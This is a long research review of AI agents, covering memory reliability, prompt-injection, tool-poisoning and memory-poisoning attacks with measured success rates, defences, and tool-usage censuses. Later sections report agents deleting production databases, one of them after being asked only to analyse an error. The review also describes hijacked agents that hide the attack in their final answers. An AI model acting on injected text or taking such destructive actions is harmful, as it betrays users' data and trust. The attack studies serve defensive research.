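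Mishra and Mishra compared memories that accumulate entries with memories that overwrite them. When a fact had changed, vector search often returned the old and new values together, and its success rate ranged from 30% to 95% depending on the model and the domain. The rate was 70% to 100% for a store that replaced the old value and 80% to 100% for a summary rewritten after every session. For the three models in the main test, switching from vector search to the summary raised the success rate by 28 to 44 percentage points.

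Combining the store with vector search performed worse than the store alone, because the search brought back outdated values. In one test, Mishra and Mishra added stale records at a rate of 30%, and success with the combined memory fell by 25 points. Contradictory and irrelevant records had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

Memory errors often arise when the system writes an entry. Spencer compared stored notes with the scripted facts behind them. Agents missed 24% of questions when the system had distorted or lost the relevant fact, but 2% when the note was accurate. The same model graded both the notes and the answers, which may exaggerate the link. A slower method that distilled the facts and then edited them made half as many errors as one-step extraction but used 4.6 times as many tokens.

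Irrelevant entries can distract an agent even when they are true. Huang and colleagues found that retrieving more entries helped agents answer questions about conversations but hurt planning in a simulated household. In the one model they examined, attention shifted from the current situation to the retrieved text. They recommend that agents retrieve fewer entries and put more work into condensing them beforehand.

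Pruning can also remove what the agent needs. One of Spencer's systems kept a fixed-size summary and dropped old content to make room. At three weeks the summary scored 5 points higher than a graph of facts, but by nine weeks it scored 12 points lower, and its score on the oldest material had fallen from 96% to 72%. Overwriting can fail too, as when a system filed a permanent allergy as a current health condition and then replaced it with a passing cold. Removing a value because a newer one contradicts it therefore seems safer than removing it because it is old, provided the system recognises which facts conflict.

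An agent can retrieve the correct entry and still take the wrong action. In 55 of MERIT's hardest episodes, vector search returned the right value, but GPT-4.1 mini used it in only 30. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the checking software missed some reformatted values. Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the renegotiated refund correctly but sometimes refused to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because its only evidence was the customer's claim. MERIT counts these refusals as failures, though many shops would want them.

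Agents also rarely admit that their memory has no answer. Spencer's layered memory scored best overall among the memory systems on the long histories, yet 124 of its 132 errors were confident and specific. Spencer has built a check that stops an agent from asserting claims supported only by other people's messages, but has not yet measured its effect on such errors. Mishra and Mishra likewise leave open how much agents would gain by verifying a remembered value before acting on it.

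### Weeks of real work

Spencer's corpus simulates nine weeks but contains only about 5,000 tokens per user, while a single web task in LongMemEval-V2 produces about 230,000. LongMemEval-V2 has a realistic volume of material, but an average question needs evidence from only one or two tasks, and the agent answers questions about past work instead of continuing it. MemoryArena requires the agent to continue past work, but its tasks average only 57 steps.

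None of these tests follows an agent and its user through several weeks of real work. In a laboratory, the agent's own notes would influence its next actions, and a mistaken note about a reagent could affect every later run. People would also replace instruments without telling the agent. Results from short histories poorly predict how quickly such errors build up. Spencer cites an experiment by Patel in which a system with limited memory correctly answered 68% of questions about changed facts, but only 28% when the conversations were 24 times as long.

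## Attack experiments on tools, memory and payments

Tool and memory benchmarks mostly test agents when nobody is trying to mislead them. Attack experiments add an adversary, who usually cannot change the model, the harness or the user's request and controls only some of the text that the agent reads while it works.

### Why outside text can misdirect an agent

Suppose the biologist asks the agent to find a reagent on a supplier's website and order a bottle. The harness puts its standing instructions, the biologist's request and the text of the web page into one prompt, which reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Dash, Ge and colleagues point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that nothing in the structure of this sequence separates instructions from data. A database can receive a command and its values separately, so that a value never runs as a command, but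 language models have no equivalent. The harness can label the web page as untrusted, but the label is more text for the model to interpret.

The harm a misdirected agent can do depends on its permissions. It can use any access its user has given it, whereas a misdirected chatbot gives a bad answer. If the agent can read the laboratory's files and send email, a sentence on the supplier's page could lead it to send out unpublished results. The mail server would accept the message because the agent's login is genuine.

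### Hostile content in tool results

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post that the US AI Safety Institute published in January 2025, reports attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the testers' strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, but the comparison is still useful because the 11% mostly reflected how weak the earlier attacks were.

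In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to a single tool result in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. When the text was not optimised, GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted in the same session in 21% to 25% of runs.

How text reaches an assistant can matter more than its wording. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested Google's consumer assistant with a false claim that favoured the more expensive of two products. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. A page without the claim never changed the recommendation. A tester who only pastes hostile text into a chat could therefore greatly overestimate an assistant's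 safety.

The timing of an attack may also affect whether it succeeds. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks on the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 60% of trials when the hostile text came with the first tool result and in none when it came with the fourth. With only 20 trials at each position, the true rate at the fourth could still be as high as 16%.

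An older benchmark suggests that the way a model connects to tools also affects how often attacks mislead it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manipulated tool responses misled 2024 models 28.4% of the time without MCP and 52.1% with it. Both the models and the protocol have changed since, so these numbers are a poor guide to current systems.

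Users may not notice a successful attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studied cases in which an agent follows the attacker's instruction, returns to the user's task and gives a final answer that shows no sign of the attack. Attackers could deliberately cause this in all four models tested.

### Misleading tool descriptions

A tool's description enters the prompt before the agent calls any tool. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) assumes that the attacker runs one MCP server, which the user has installed alongside legitimate ones. The attacker can write that server's descriptions and replies but cannot change the user's messages or the framework's code. Shaikh and Montaruli put a secret in the agent's working folder and logged any contact with an address that represented the attacker's. In July 2026 they ran 45 scenarios with 18 models, through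 11 agent frameworks and one plain model interface.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the scored runs, counting several outcomes as success. The secret reached the attacker's address in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. That share probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called a dummy tool on the attacker's server, which logged the call but forwarded nothing.

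The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models are not always safer, as the two from Mistral show. Models can also fail after recognising an attack. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

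Attacks can also fail for reasons other than resistance. Those on the AG2 framework succeeded only 4.6% of the time, because its software rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each combination could finish the user's task without an attack, so some of the apparent safety may come from a general inability to complete tasks.

None of the frameworks checked what the descriptions contained, and nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft replied that its documentation already describes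 MCP servers as trusted. Each reply makes some sense for one piece of software, but together they leave whoever installs the server to check the descriptions.

Websites can also offer tools to agents. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), misleading names and descriptions led three models to call the attacker's tool in 59% of runs on average. The agents still completed 81% of their tasks, so a user who looked only at the outcome would often have seen nothing wrong. A plausible name without a misleading description worked in 39% of runs.

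### False entries in durable memory

Hostile text in a tool result can normally affect an agent only while the agent is reading it, but if the agent saves the text, it can take effect weeks later. Dash and colleagues describe four ways the text can be saved. It may contain an instruction to save something, or the agent may save it under a general instruction to keep useful information. The harness may include it in a summary when it shortens the history, or the agent may include it in a reusable procedure that it writes after finishing a task. In tests on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, attackers who controlled only outside content succeeded in about 50% of attempts on average, and the agents retrieved the planted material in 41%.

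*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage separately. The attacker controls a document that the user shares with an assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false statement about the user. When the statement concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the statement was meant to change how the assistant later used its tools, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%.

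The effect of a stored false memory depended on the topic of the later request. For related requests that involved tools, the system retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time, and agents that retrieved it acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 13% and 18%. Attacks on related tasks succeeded all the way from the document to the harmful action in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. The rates varied mostly because the models differed much more in what they saved than in what they did with it afterwards.

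Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the memory on each site. Because they had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, the result shows that real products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often an average attack would succeed.

The design of the memory matters as well. Yang and colleagues followed their single hostile tool result through later sessions with five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6-Luna. Graphiti is the graph software behind Zep, and Letta is the successor to MemGPT. The figures are the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session:

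| Memory system | Ordinary attack | Attack optimised for that system | With about 50 harmless sessions already stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |

The systems rank differently from column to column, so a ranking based on ordinary attacks would mislead a buyer. Letta looked fairly safe until the attacker adapted to it. Graphiti usually kept the hostile text, but its search returns short facts instead of the original messages. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts omitted the attacker's instruction.

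Older harmless memories seem to offer some protection because they compete with the false one for retrieval. The last column exaggerates this effect because those runs also mixed tasks from four areas. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found similar protection in older models, where correct entries on the same subject cut one Llama model's attack rate to zero. A new agent with an empty memory may therefore be most at risk.

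False memories can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may record what it did and so create a second entry with the same content. Yang and colleagues saw this in all five systems, and more often after they optimised the attack. Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove the false memory.

### Shopping agents and signed mandates

AP2's mandates let a shop and a bank check what a user authorised. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. A merchant who controlled one product description got that product ranked first in all ten runs. In a separate test, a dishonest user obtained another customer's data in two of ten runs. The study used one shopping task and ten runs per test, so it shows that such attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would work.

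Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the sample agent that comes with AP2 v0.2. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who writes the product listings.

| What the merchant wants | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| The agent builds a cart with wrong items, prices or payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
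| The agent picks a more expensive product because of a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% of 90 |

These rates come from the last of several rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. In the first round, the payment-details attack worked in 32% of cases and the cart attack in 14%.

The false claim might state, for example, that the cheaper product has been discontinued. It contains no instruction, so it is not strictly a prompt injection, and a model trained to ignore commands in web pages has no command to ignore. A human shopper might believe the claim too. It misled 17 Google models between 23% and 73% of the time, GPT-5.5 41% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 1.2% of the time. Claude Opus 5 often declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, asked the merchant about availability or suggested another product.

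### What a valid signature protects

If somebody misled the agent before the signing, the signed data already contain the attacker's choice, and the signature protects that choice from alteration.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a test system. A user wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation. The shopping agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no list of permitted payees. A second agent is supposed to object, but a software update has loosened its instructions. The approval screen presents the $80 as headroom, and the user accepts. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and the mandate passes every check. The paper shows the attack can work but does not report how often it would.

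Limits that do match the user's wishes still prevent a lot of harm. Louck and colleagues took manipulations that had succeeded against 27 models and applied two of AP2's limits, a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount:

| Manipulation | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the attacker's account | 634 | The payee list blocks all of them |
| The price is higher than displayed | 534 | A maximum equal to the displayed price blocks all of them |
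| The cart has an extra item but the same total | 597 | Neither limit blocks any |
| The agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum blocks all of them, but a generous budget does not |

In the earlier example of the $94 shoes, the $99.99 limit means a dishonest merchant could overcharge by at most $5.99. The mandate also named the product by number, so a merchant could not influence which product the agent chose. A user who asks for "good running shoes under $200" gives a dishonest merchant much more room to overcharge and to influence the agent's choice.

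Limits help only if somebody sets them, and the AP2 sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty. Even when set, limits cannot stop the agent from looking up another customer's payment details, because the lookup happens before any mandate exists.

### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to warn the model. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find warnings against false memories. The warnings they found cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories from 95% to 6%. When the attacker could adapt to the warnings, the rate rose to 65% for Kimi K2.6 and from 1% to 15% for GPT-5.5. A simpler warning combined with markers around outside text did better on these two models, holding the success rate of adaptive attacks to about 3%. But it did worse than the optimised warnings on GPT-5.4 (26% against 3%) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (56% against 25%).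 On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both defences stopped nearly every attack. The optimised warnings did not stop models from saving memories when users asked them to, but the researchers did not measure the effect on other tasks.

Software can also scan text before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner for tool descriptions that rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the wrongly flagged descriptions mentioned another tool for a good reason. In a stress test by Louck and colleagues, a scanner for product listings wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases. Attackers who could see its verdicts and retry got 79% of their cart instructions past it.

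A stronger approach is to separate untrusted data from decisions. In CaMeL, one model plans the actions without reading outside text, and another reads that text but cannot use tools. According to Louck and colleagues, this reduces usefulness by several percentage points. Rewording hostile text should not help an attacker much, because the model that reads it cannot act, though this is an inference from the design and not a test result. False data can still affect the agent's decisions. For example, if the reading model's output wrongly lists the cheaper product as out of stock, the agent may buy the expensive one.

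Narrow permissions are more dependable where they apply. Louck and colleagues changed AP2's payment lookup so that the agent can no longer specify a customer. Instead, it receives a single-use token tied to the logged-in user, one merchant and one cart. No wording in a product listing can make the agent fetch somebody else's details. The change produced no false alarms in their tests.

Fixed code can also check the transaction instead of the text. Louck and colleagues' software records each product and price when the merchant displays it, and later rejects a cart with an item that was not displayed, a changed price, a wrong total or a different payee. It caught all seven types of cart manipulation they tried, without false alarms, and rewording the listing does not affect the checks. An attacker can still influence which product the agent chooses. The checks accepted all 68 carts in which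 a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because the merchant had displayed that product at that price.

Only the user can judge such a choice, so Louck and colleagues added a confirmation step. If the user has set no budget and the cart contains something more expensive than the cheapest match, the software asks the user to confirm. It did so in all 68 cases. It also asked in all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product without a budget, and in none of the eight with one. A merchant can avoid the question by making the promoted product the cheapest match. The test also didn't measure whether people would read the question before approving.

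The user in the camera example did approve the $80 limit. Aviv and colleagues therefore want the approval screen to show the exact maximum, and want fixed code to reject any maximum above the one the user asked for. The code would then stop the purchase even if the user didn't notice the difference.

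## What is known from agents in use

Benchmarks and attack experiments test agents in situations that researchers set up. Agents doing ordinary work are harder to observe, because most of their tool calls appear only in the private logs of the companies that run them. Researchers have therefore counted what they can see from outside, mainly the tools developers publish and the software people install.

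### A census of published tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools on public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Most came from a GitHub search for projects that mentioned "mcp server", and the rest from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard documentation, unrelated code and projects without clearly defined tools, which left 19,388 servers.

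The same model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The heating block's `set_temperature` would be an action tool, while a tool that only reported the temperature would be a perception tool. People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 items each without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time. Claude also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Agreement on these matches was 78%, but that figure covers only the 12 broadest categories.

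Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of the tools. Only 36% of the tools were action tools, but their share measured by downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mostly because of servers that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post about the same research, gives the starting share as 24%, but the same final share as the full paper, 65%. The paper does not explain the difference. The blog post also reports signs of AI assistance in the code of 29% of servers, compared with 28% in the paper, and its count of payment servers ends in January 2026, a month before the paper's. The two were probably calculated from slightly different versions of the data. The earliest months also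 had few downloads, with about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026, so a small correction could easily move the starting share by three points.

Some of the growth is in areas where mistakes are serious. The number of servers that can carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools for processing images but none for authorising prescriptions.

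### Why a download is not an action

Stein calls the download figures "usage", but they record installations, not whether an agent ever called the tools. Counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it distorts the figures further. Suppose the heating block's server has one tool that reads the temperature and three that change settings. If the biologist installs it and the agent only reads the temperature, the census still counts four uses, three of them actions.

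Installation counts can also overstate or understate how much a server is used. A coding agent that starts on a new virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while a laboratory that keeps a local copy adds only one download, however often it uses the server. Remote servers need no download, and the July revision of MCP made them easier to run, so download counts will probably miss a growing part of what agents do.

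Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and downloads are concentrated in a few of these. On npm, one of the two package registries in the study, 13 servers received 79% of the downloads. If Claude misclassified the tools of one very popular server, the 65% figure could change noticeably, even if nearly all of Claude's other labels were right. The rise in action tools is probably real, given its size. It is best understood as a change in what developers install and try out, as Stein also interprets it.

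The growing popularity of general-purpose tools creates another problem for this kind of census. Tools for open-ended settings, such as the web or a computer's command line, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. The name `send_payment` gives a good idea of what an agent might do with the tool, but the name of a tool that clicks a mouse does not. Stein acknowledges that the monitoring of tools will become less informative if this trend continues.

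### A larger collection and a count of real calls

Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) describes a collection almost four times as large as Stein's, with 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings, which the AI company gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. Cohere searched more directories, and Stein excluded projects without a star, so the two totals don't show how much the number of tools grew in the three months between them. Both found that most of the tools they could match to an occupation belong to computing.

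Cohere applied a stricter test than Stein, who matched each tool to the closest O\*NET task. Cohere checked whether the tool performs that task from beginning to end. Only 2.6% of the tools did, or about 18,000. Many of the others perform a smaller step. The heater tool would probably be one of them, since setting a temperature is a small part of running an assay. Of the 923 occupations that Cohere checked, 419 had no matching tools.

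Cohere describes every published tool as a record of a task that somebody judged fully automatable, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 97.4% of the tools do not complete a recorded task. It also treats 2.6% as a minimum because companies have private tools it could not count. Those tools can only add to the 18,000, but they could lower the percentage if most of them also perform small steps. Cohere states that the collection measures supply, not adoption.

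The best public figures on actual tool calls come from companies. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, reports that its MCP server receives more than five million tool calls every working day from over a million monthly users. Nearly a third of the calls write data, such as a new task or a changed status, and the rest only read it.

That is about half the share of action tools in Stein's downloads. The two numbers measure different things, and one company's project tracker cannot represent all agents, but they illustrate how much the tools people install can differ from the tools agents call. An agent may need to read several records before it changes one. Even so, nearly a third of five million calls is well over a million changes a day. Atlassian's announcement is promotional and gives no figure for how many of these changes were wrong or later reversed.

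### Agents that hire people

An agent without a robot can get physical work done by paying a person. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace for this, opened in February 2026. Software can post tasks there through a programming interface or an MCP server, and people can post them on the website.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Each poster's identifier has a prefix that depends on how the poster logged in. By this measure, 47 tasks came through MCP and 52 through the programming interface, so 99 tasks (32.7%) came through automated channels. One task was to deliver an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another was to supply photographs of a glacier with the location data intact.

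The channel does not prove that an AI agent chose to post the task, because a person can use the programming interface directly or tell an agent exactly what to write. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 42% of consecutive posts through automated channels were less than a minute apart, compared with 17% on the website, and that one account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds. This is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script without a language model can post just as fast. The 32.7% could also be too low, because software that operates a browser would look like a person using the website.

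Five accounts produced 49 of the 99 automated postings. The automated share of all postings fell from about 39% in the marketplace's first five days to 24% afterwards, so a study carried out a week earlier or later could have found a noticeably different figure.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, took a second snapshot on 31 May. Almost all of its listings came from the same marketplace:

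| | 20 February | 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks analysed | 303 | 779 |
| Signs of an agent | 99 posted through automated channels | 72 with a requester labelled "agent" or "bot" |
| Physical work | 14 that someone had to do on site | 378 that involved acting in the physical world |

The two studies counted different things, so their figures of 33% and 9% do not show that agents' share of the postings fell. In February the marketplace labelled all 99 tasks from automated channels "human", so counting by label would have found no agents among them. The rows on physical work are not comparable either, because a task can involve physical action, such as photographing one's own kitchen, without requiring the worker to go to a particular place.

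In May, 75% of the tasks with an agent or bot label involved physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled "human". The 72 tasks came from only 20 names, and 30 of the tasks were research fieldwork. YeckehZaare chose one of the main comparisons after seeing the data, so he presents the difference as a hypothesis.

Little is known about whether any of this led to physical action. The February tasks offered 12,049 places for workers. Workers had filled 2.4% of them going by Mehta and Deshkumar's text, or 0.8% going by their table. They also report that the 14 on-site tasks made up 8.3% of tasks, which is correct for the 168 tasks still open but not for all 303. One of the researchers applied for a small social media task, completed it and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. In the May snapshot, requesters had cancelled more than half of the tasks.

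An agent that hires someone also has to check whether the person did the work. Of the 72 May tasks with an agent or bot label, 57% called for a photo but only two called for proof of location. A worker might therefore get paid for sending an old photo from somewhere else.

Mehta and Deshkumar focused mainly on misuse, such as paying people to create accounts under false pretences. They wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 tasks, only one of them wrongly. This test is circular because they developed the rules after labelling the same tasks, although they argue that doing so avoids circularity. Rules written this way will usually do worse on new tasks.

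### What one bank found necessary

The Brazilian bank Nubank uses agents to answer customers' questions and, in some cases, to act on their accounts. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these agents. It recommends building the systems for identity, actions and logs before writing any prompts, because those systems remain useful when the bank changes models.

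Gupta and colleagues require every action to be idempotent, so that if the model repeats an order for a replacement card, the customer receives only one. The agent may tell the customer that the card is on its way only after the tool has explicitly reported success. This rule addresses the false reports of completion that Li observed in simulated failures, but it depends on the tool's report being correct.

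The bank logs the inputs, outputs, duration and errors of every tool call. It masks sensitive details in the log, limits who can read it and keeps it for a period set by law. Masking an address protects the customer, but an investigator may then need another record to find out where the agent sent the card.

Gupta and colleagues also leave the model fewer chances to make mistakes. Most agents of this kind need only 5 to 15 tools. If a question needs data from both the delivery company and the bank's order system, fixed code fetches both in a single call, so the model cannot query the two systems in the wrong order or lose a result. When the agent is unsure or cannot get the data it needs, it transfers the conversation to a person. A new version starts with 1% to 5% of traffic, which limits how many customers a bad version can affect.

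In live comparisons, customer satisfaction with the card-delivery agent was 37 points higher than with a baseline version, on a scale that subtracts the share of unhappy customers from the share of enthusiastic ones. The share of customers who solved their problem without a person was 29 points higher. But the baseline version could only look up help articles and transfer customers to staff, so much of the gain may come from letting the agent look up deliveries and replace cards. Satisfaction was still 10 points lower than with expert staff, and for the agent that handles debts it was 23.6 points lower.

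Gupta and colleagues did not test an agent without the rules, so these results do not show how many duplicate cards or wrong actions the rules prevented. The evidence for the rules is one operator's experience, supported by the simulated failures described earlier.

The bank also uses language models to check conversations. The check on how the agent had handled delivery data agreed with human analysts 73% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have matched them 57% of the time. Checks of this quality can help compare two versions of an agent across thousands of conversations, but they are a poor way to decide what happened in a disputed conversation.

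### Deleted data and what the records showed

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that a single request to the cloud provider Railway removed both the database and the backups stored with it.

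Railway gives the same account of the request. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer, and that Railway's system treated the request like any other with a valid token. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed deletion. So the request was authenticated, although nobody at PocketOS had decided that the agent should delete anything. A valid token identifies an account, and Railway would have accepted the same request from a person or an ordinary script. An investigator would probably need records from the user's computer to establish that an agent sent the request.

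The reason for the deletion is less certain than the deletion itself. The agent was apparently trying to fix a problem with mismatched credentials, and Crane wrote in the headline that it "confessed in writing". The Verge warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action, so the request and its time are much firmer evidence.

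The loss soon became obvious because rental companies could no longer see recent bookings. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, PocketOS staff began to rebuild the missing records from payment receipts and email logs, which were stored where the agent's token could not reach them. Railway then restored the database from separate off-site backups. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back.

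Railway already had a way to delay some deletions, but requests like this one took effect immediately. The company has since extended the delay to cover them, so customers now have 48 hours to undo such a deletion. That would have been enough time for PocketOS, but it would not help a laboratory that first looks for a deleted archive the following month.

A second case on Railway involved the company's own built-in agent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a user called johanstivenrengifo reports that the agent, asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk, then created empty replacements. The disk held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. The user asked the agent to reverse the change, but learned that it had made no copy beforehand. The post gives the disk's identifier, which Railway could use to look up what had happened. The user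 later marked the discussion as solved, although nobody had replied, so the public record does not show whether the data was recovered.

The request in this case was for analysis, which ordinarily means reading without changing anything. Read access to the database's settings and logs would have been enough for the job, and an agent limited to that access could not have deleted the disk, whatever it concluded about the error.

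Backups do not always restore everything. The Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that the developer recovered only part of the data. The title quotes the agent's admission, which at least made the loss known. But an agent that believes it is working on a test database has no reason to report a deletion until something reveals the mistake.

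Other reports give too little detail to answer the same questions. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, describes how an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server. Without the server's log or an account from the people who ran the agent, outsiders cannot tell what it was asked to do or which commands it sent. The same is true of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, about a coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

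Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. However, the true number is almost certainly higher, because companies rarely publicise their accidents.

Public cases also overrepresent failures that are easy to notice. A missing database can stop a business the same day, but if an agent enters the wrong return date for one rental car, the company may blame the customer and never check the agent's log.

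## Trials on laboratory and industrial equipment

Instruments on physical equipment can often measure whether an agent's action worked, which is useful for studying agents. The best-documented trial took place at QuEra, whose quantum computers control atoms with lasers. The company tested a laser-recovery program that Claude had written, with no model running during the test.

### A laser that looks locked

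QuEra's lasers have to hold their frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. A feedback loop locks each laser by measuring its drift and correcting it. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes three layers of control inside the titanium-sapphire laser used in the trial. One filter makes wide adjustments, a second makes finer ones, and a fast piezoelectric element makes the final small corrections.

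The laser tends to run at certain wavelengths, called modes, and a knock or electrical noise can push it from one mode into another. The fast control can't bring it back, and returning the coarse control to its old position may not work, because the laser can be stable in the wrong mode and appear locked. Someone has to push the coarse control past a threshold, ease it back, and check the result against an absolute wavelength reference. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, sometimes after a drive to the laboratory at night.

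Four specialists had already written a recovery script by hand. According to noze's summary of Anthropic's case study, the script copied what a person does at the bench. It worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

QuEra gave Claude the same problem and control of a testbed worth about $0.7 million, within limits set by people. The work went round in a loop, with a fresh instance of Claude for each step:

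1. One instance proposed a change that might make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Another wrote the change into the script.
3. A third ran the script on the live laser and logged every step.
4. A fourth read the log and decided what to change next.

The loop ran hundreds of times overnight. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and worked 96% of the time. The biggest change was to the script's structure. It used to run the same sequence every time, but now it reads the instruments first and bases its steps on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls.

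QuEra's engineers decided the scope of the work and what would count as proof. Evgeny Ostroumov, the team's laser expert, more than once stopped the agent from pursuing something that looked right but was wrong. QuEra (2026) adds in its press release that engineers reviewed every step. Hundreds of runs were unattended, so they presumably did much of this review the next day.

### 695 recoveries in 700 trials

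For the final test, QuEra induced seven types of fault, including blocked beams, vibration, electrical noise and frequency jumps, 100 times each. The program received no information about the cause. It could report success only if one signal confirmed a lock and the measured wavelength matched the target.

The program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 98.3% to 99.7%, if the trials were independent.

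That interval applies only to this mixture of faults. The test drew on the same set of disturbances as the development work, so it provides little evidence of how the program would handle a new kind of fault. The test also gave the seven types equal weight, but real faults won't be equally common. If all five misses belonged to one type, the success rate for that type was 95%, and the program's success rate on a machine that mostly had that type of fault would be lower than the overall rate.

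QuEra attributes the five misses to a single condition of the rig, not to the program's logic. Each time, the program correctly reported that it had not recovered the laser, and the laser was locked again before the next trial. Reporting the failure is much better than falsely reporting success, which could let a computation continue at the wrong frequency. The five misses should still count as failures, because a program that works unattended also has to handle the condition of the rig.

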